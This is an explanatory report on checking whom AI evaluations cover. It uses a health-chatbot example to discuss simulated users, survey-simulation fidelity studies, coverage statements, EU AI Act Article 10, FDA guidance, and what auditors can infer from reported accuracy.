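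Part of the measured gap comes from how the researchers set the difficulty levels, which was by running each task five times with a simulated customer. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs and landing in the 0% level. Real customers succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks in that level, but new simulated customers would probably have succeeded on some of them too. This doesn't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups faced the same tasks. The researchers also compared every group with the same generic simulated customer, so they did not test whether a simulator told to use a particular dialect would do better.

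The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. The same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that tests with only one simulator could mistake the simulator's effect for a property of its own product.

Despite these faults, simulation is useful as a cheap first test because it can expose real errors. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in reply to an invented message, the company can fix the fault before any real person encounters it. Simulated users can also reveal broken instructions, and the failures they find can help the company decide which group to test first. A run without failures is much weaker evidence than a run with them, since real people may ask things that the simulator never would.

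### Checking simulated people against real ones

Simulated survey respondents are another way to see what language models know about groups. Researchers usually judge them by whether they give each answer as often as real people do. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that a simulator can pass this test with respondents who are unlike real people. If half of a population is religious and half is conservative, the simulator can match both figures and still combine the two traits in ways that rarely occur in that population.

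Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, treats each person as a list of answers to 100 questions. For every real person, it finds the distance to the most similar simulated person. It takes the 95th percentile of these distances, to reflect the people the simulation covers badly, and divides that by the same percentile for distances between real people. If the two percentiles were 0.25 and 0.20, the gap would be 1.25. A second sample of real people would score about 1.

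Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on two US surveys, asking each to imitate people with given characteristics such as age and sex.

| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

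Drawing each answer separately covered real people better than any of the six models, even though it ignores every connection between a person's opinions. The comparison favours the two statistical methods, because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. Larger models and more reasoning sometimes helped, but no setting beat the method in the last row.

Some of the models produced people who resembled typical respondents and did not cover unusual ones. These models would therefore be a poor tool for a company looking for neglected users.

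da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, ask whether a model knows how groups differ. They score accuracy for each group, the amount of variation between groups, and "structure", which measures whether the same pairs of groups are similar or different in the simulation as in the survey. They divided people from the World Values Survey into as many as 687 groups by country, age, education and other characteristics. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of obtaining answers, the median accuracy was about 0.83 out of 1, but the median for structure was only about 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164.

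A developer who wants to know how a missing group differs from the groups it has tested needs simulated answers that capture differences between people, more than it needs accurate ones. Training a model further on a country's survey answers did not help with this either. Versions adapted to Mexico came closer to the average Mexican answer but were no better at showing differences among Mexicans. The survey questions were about happiness, politics, religion and trust, so the scores may not carry over to health questions.

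Describing each simulated person in more detail has limits too. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Suchecki and Florès gave two language models the characteristics of 14,000 real Europeans and asked the models 15 questions that these people had already answered. The correlations between the simulated answers and the matching person's answers were only 0.28 and 0.26. People with the same characteristics often disagree, so even a perfect estimate of the average answer for each set of characteristics would have reached only about 0.44. Suchecki and Florès support using simulated people to explore ideas, try out questionnaires and compare broad groups, but not to stand in for individuals or to study differences within a group.

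All of these checks need real people from the group. Kumagae and Kaneko used only groups with at least 100 respondents, and da Silva and colleagues needed survey answers from every group they scored. The chatbot company has no real older minority-language speakers to compare with its simulated ones. It could check the simulator on the three groups it has tested, but Seshadri and colleagues found that the same simulator's error can be nearly twice as large for one group as for another.

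Using a second language model to judge whether the simulated users are realistic doesn't help, because the judge may have learned from the same sources as the simulator. If both models have seen little of a dialect, the simulator may write an easy version of it and the judge may accept that version as realistic. In the earlier example of two populations that differ only in the missing group, the company would generate the same simulated users whether the chatbot's true accuracy for the group was 90% or 40%.

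Once the company has tested real people, it can combine their results with simulated ones, much as the doubly robust methods combine ratings from people and language models. The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts each person's result. If the correlation between simulated and real results were 0.28, as with the Europeans' opinions, adding unlimited simulated users would make 310 real testers about as informative as 336 real testers without simulation.

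## Writing and checking a coverage statement

If the chatbot company publishes only its 90.2% result, outsiders can't tell that the test included no older minority-language speakers. A coverage statement is a short document, published next to the results, that lets outsiders check whom the results describe. The company already has nearly everything it needs to write one.

| Item | Sample statement for the health chatbot |
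|---|---|
| Target population | All adults living in the country in the two years after launch, about four million people, each counted once |
| Unit tested | 2,000 people, one question each |
| Sampling frame | Members of an online testing platform, aged 18 to 80, who could read instructions in the majority language |
| Exclusions | People who refused to let the company keep their questions, accounts that shared an internet address, and questions that clinicians could not mark |
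| Population data | National census |
| Majority language, 18–64 | 60% of adults; 1,600 testers; 92% accuracy |
| Majority language, 65 or over | 20% of adults; 300 testers; 84% accuracy |
| Minority language, 18–64 | 15% of adults; 100 testers; 80% accuracy |
| Minority language, 65 or over | 5% of adults; 0 testers; accuracy unknown |
| Cells with fewer than 30 testers | One: minority language, 65 or over |
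| Uncovered share | 5% of adults, about 200,000 people |
| Accuracy without reweighting | 90.2% among testers |
| Accuracy with reweighting | 88.4% (margin of error 1.8 points) for the 95% of adults in tested cells |
| Accuracy for all adults | 84.0–89.0%, or about 82–91% with sampling error |
| Assumptions | None about the empty cell; in other cells, testers resemble the people not tested |
| Groups not assessed | Adults who are offline, over 80 or homeless, and people who have trouble reading |

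A real statement would also give the year of the census, the wording of its language question, the date of the test and the version of the model.

Readers will remember one number, so the company should choose it carefully. A fair short version of the statement would be "88.4% accurate for 95% of adults; not tested with minority-language speakers aged 65 or over".

The last two rows are the easiest to leave out, but the ranges in the rows above depend on both. For example, counting offline majority-language speakers aged 65 or over as uncovered would widen the range for all adults to 77.3–90.3%.

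The company should choose its cells and its minimum count before it sees any results. Otherwise it could merge the two minority-language groups afterwards and report an uncovered share of zero.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 covers these systems' data. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

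Under paragraph 3, training, validation and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the provider intends the system to be used. That wording extends to people who never touch the system, such as job applicants whom an employer's software ranks. (The Act's "validation data" are partly for tuning a model, so its rules on "testing data" matter most for coverage.)

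Paragraph 2 of Article 10 lists what providers must examine, including where the data came from, how they cleaned it, what they assume it represents and whether it contains harmful biases. They must also identify gaps "that prevent compliance" and ways to address them. This duty is the closest the article comes to requiring a count of empty cells. But the article sets no threshold for "sufficiently representative", so a provider would have to judge whether leaving out 5% of adults counts as a gap that prevents compliance.

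A provider may combine data sets to meet the requirements. The chatbot company could therefore keep its original test and add a separate one with 310 older minority-language speakers.

None of this binds providers yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Those standards could make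 "sufficiently representative" more precise.

### FDA guidance on intended patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more specific than Article 10. It recommends that test data sufficiently represent the "intended use population", the patients the manufacturer intends the device for.

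Manufacturers should describe patients' age, sex, race, ethnicity and disease, and show how the test data are distributed across these characteristics. If a characteristic is missing from the records, they should explain why and justify using the data without it. The FDA also suggests testing at three or more geographically diverse US sites.

The draft also asks for results by subgroup. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients to support the claim statistically. Otherwise the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" in each subgroup and gives no minimum.

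Most devices also need a public summary. The draft recommends that this summary describe the demographics of the training data, the test data and the intended patients. A reader could then compare the test data with the intended patients, although the manufacturer may leave out trade secrets.

| Item | Article 10 | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Yes | Yes, with sites, dates and exclusion criteria |
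| Comparison with the intended population | Data must be "sufficiently representative" | Yes, including demographics |
| Results by group | Not specified, though providers must look for biases | Yes |
| Minimum count per group | No | No |
| Uncovered share | No | No |
| Publication | Not required by this article | Yes, in the public summary |

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not be legally binding. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, has used stronger language, saying that AI algorithms are "required" to be trained on data that reflect the intended patients and "should" be validated in those patients, according to MedTech Dive.

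Rules for generative AI, the kind behind the chatbot, are less advanced. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to gather views on how to regulate medical devices that use it. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market at the time used generative AI in a regulated way.

### What developers disclose

Few published studies of commercial radiology AI give enough detail to fill in the rows for individual groups. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 products in June 2026. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that only 77 of the studies (14%), covering 52 products, gave both demographic details and results by subgroup. Studies had not become more likely to report subgroup performance over time.

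For tuberculosis detection, 67% of the reported datasets were at risk of being too small to compare men and women reliably. Sex usually divides a dataset into two large groups, so comparisons across several age bands or ethnic groups would often be even less reliable. A hospital choosing a product can't tell from the missing results whether the tests left these groups out.

Lunde (2026) looked for clinical trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of these, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, meaning one planned before researchers collected the results. Twelve had posted results, and three had evaluated outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The studies often had small, homogeneous groups of patients and excluded vulnerable people.

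The share of devices that have been tested may be higher than 2.5%, because a manufacturer can test software on stored scans without registering a trial, and Lunde's searches may have missed some trials. A prospective trial can also leave out the same groups as a test on stored scans. The review is therefore stronger evidence that benefits to patients remain unproven than that validation left out particular groups.

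Developers of general-purpose AI models describe tests and risks in documents called system cards, but these models can do so many things that they have no obvious target population. MedTech Dive similarly reports that the limits of a generative medical device's intended use are harder to know because the device may accept open-ended questions and perform many tasks. The UK's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* warns that AI medical devices may show capabilities beyond their validated scope.

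A developer can still name a target population for each claim. For a score on health questions, it might be adults who ask the assistant about their health in the countries where it is available. An auditor should look for this statement in the system card. A list of supported languages shows who can use the product, but it doesn't show whether the score holds for them. If the benchmark behind the score never defined its target users, naming a population in the system card won't show whether the benchmark covered it.

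### Warning signs for auditors

An auditor can calculate the accuracy a company has implicitly assumed for an untested group. Suppose the chatbot company reports 87.6% accuracy for all adults. The three tested cells contribute 0.60 × 92 + 0.20 × 84 + 0.15 × 80, or 84.0 points. The remaining 3.6 points must come from the untested 5%, so the company has assumed an accuracy of 3.6 / 0.05, or 72%, for that group.

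| Accuracy reported for all adults | Accuracy implied for the untested 5% |
|---|---|
| 87.6% | 72% |
| 88.4% | 88% |
| 90.2% | 124% |

The 88% is optimistic. The 124% is impossible, which shows that the company did not weight its results to match the population.

This check requires the original population shares. If the company leaves the row with zero testers out of its table, the remaining shares add up to 95%, and the auditor can see that a group is missing. But if the company rescales the three shares to 63.2%, 21.1% and 15.8%, they add up to about 100%, and the auditor can't tell from the total that a group is missing.

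A group's share of the test set means little without its share of a reference population. If 15% of testers were 65 or over but 25% of adults are that old, the test underrepresents older adults. A category called "other" needs a list of the groups in it and a count for each. A single representativeness score needs the same list and counts, because the chatbot's test scores 0.80 out of 1 on the GRI even though a whole group is missing.

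The auditor should also compare the stated target population with the people who can use the product. The company could cut its uncovered share to zero by declaring that the chatbot is not intended for older minority-language speakers. That would be a real restriction if the company told them so and offered them another service. If it kept advertising to them, the chatbot would still not be validated for them, but the uncovered share would no longer include them.

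"No significant differences between groups" is another phrase to question, unless the statement says how large a difference the test could have detected.

### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

To count its testers by age and language, the company has to ask for both. A minority language can reveal someone's ethnic origin, and EU law treats both ethnic origin and the health questions themselves as sensitive. The 2026 amendment moved the AI Act's rule on using sensitive data to look for bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems may use such data, with safeguards, when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Simulated users can't show how well a model works for an untested group, so the condition that other data would not work may often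 be met.

The proposed article would also cover other AI systems and models, according to a paper from the Council of the European Union. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies responded that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope.

Publishing the counts carries less risk than collecting the data. The company can write "1–29" for a small cell instead of the exact number, but it should show a zero as zero, because an empty cell contains no testers to identify. It must also check that readers can't work out a hidden number by subtraction. If the fourth cell had four testers, anyone could find that number by subtracting the other three cells from a published total of 2,004. Rounding the total would prevent this.

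Expense and delay are stronger objections to new testing than to disclosure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comments address the FDA's whole approach to generative AI, not coverage statements in particular. The chatbot company could write its statement from test records and a census table, but reaching the missing group by area sampling would require questioning thousands of adults.

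Disclosure can also help a developer decide where to spend money on testing. *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025), a summary from the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that describing the data used to train health AI is a practical way to set priorities for validation. Describing the test data would help set those priorities more directly. Disclosure costs more for a company that never recorded its testers' characteristics, but the company can at least publish its sampling frame and say that it can't calculate an uncovered share.

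Lawyers may worry that a published coverage gap will be used as evidence against the company. If the chatbot harms an older minority-language speaker, her lawyer could point out that the company knew it had never tested the product with people like her. But her lawyer might find the same thing in the company's internal records, and advertising 90.2% accuracy to all adults without disclosing the gap could lead to a claim that the company misled them. Which risk is greater depends on the country's law and on what the company promised.

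Publishing the gap doesn't make the product safe for the missing group. The FDA's draft warns that telling users about a significant risk to some of them may not be enough to control it. The company might also have to block certain questions, refer people to a nurse or delay the launch for that group.

A company that voluntarily discloses gaps in its testing may look worse than a competitor that tested fewer groups and published nothing. A rule requiring every developer to complete the same table would reduce that disadvantage and let buyers compare which groups each developer left out.
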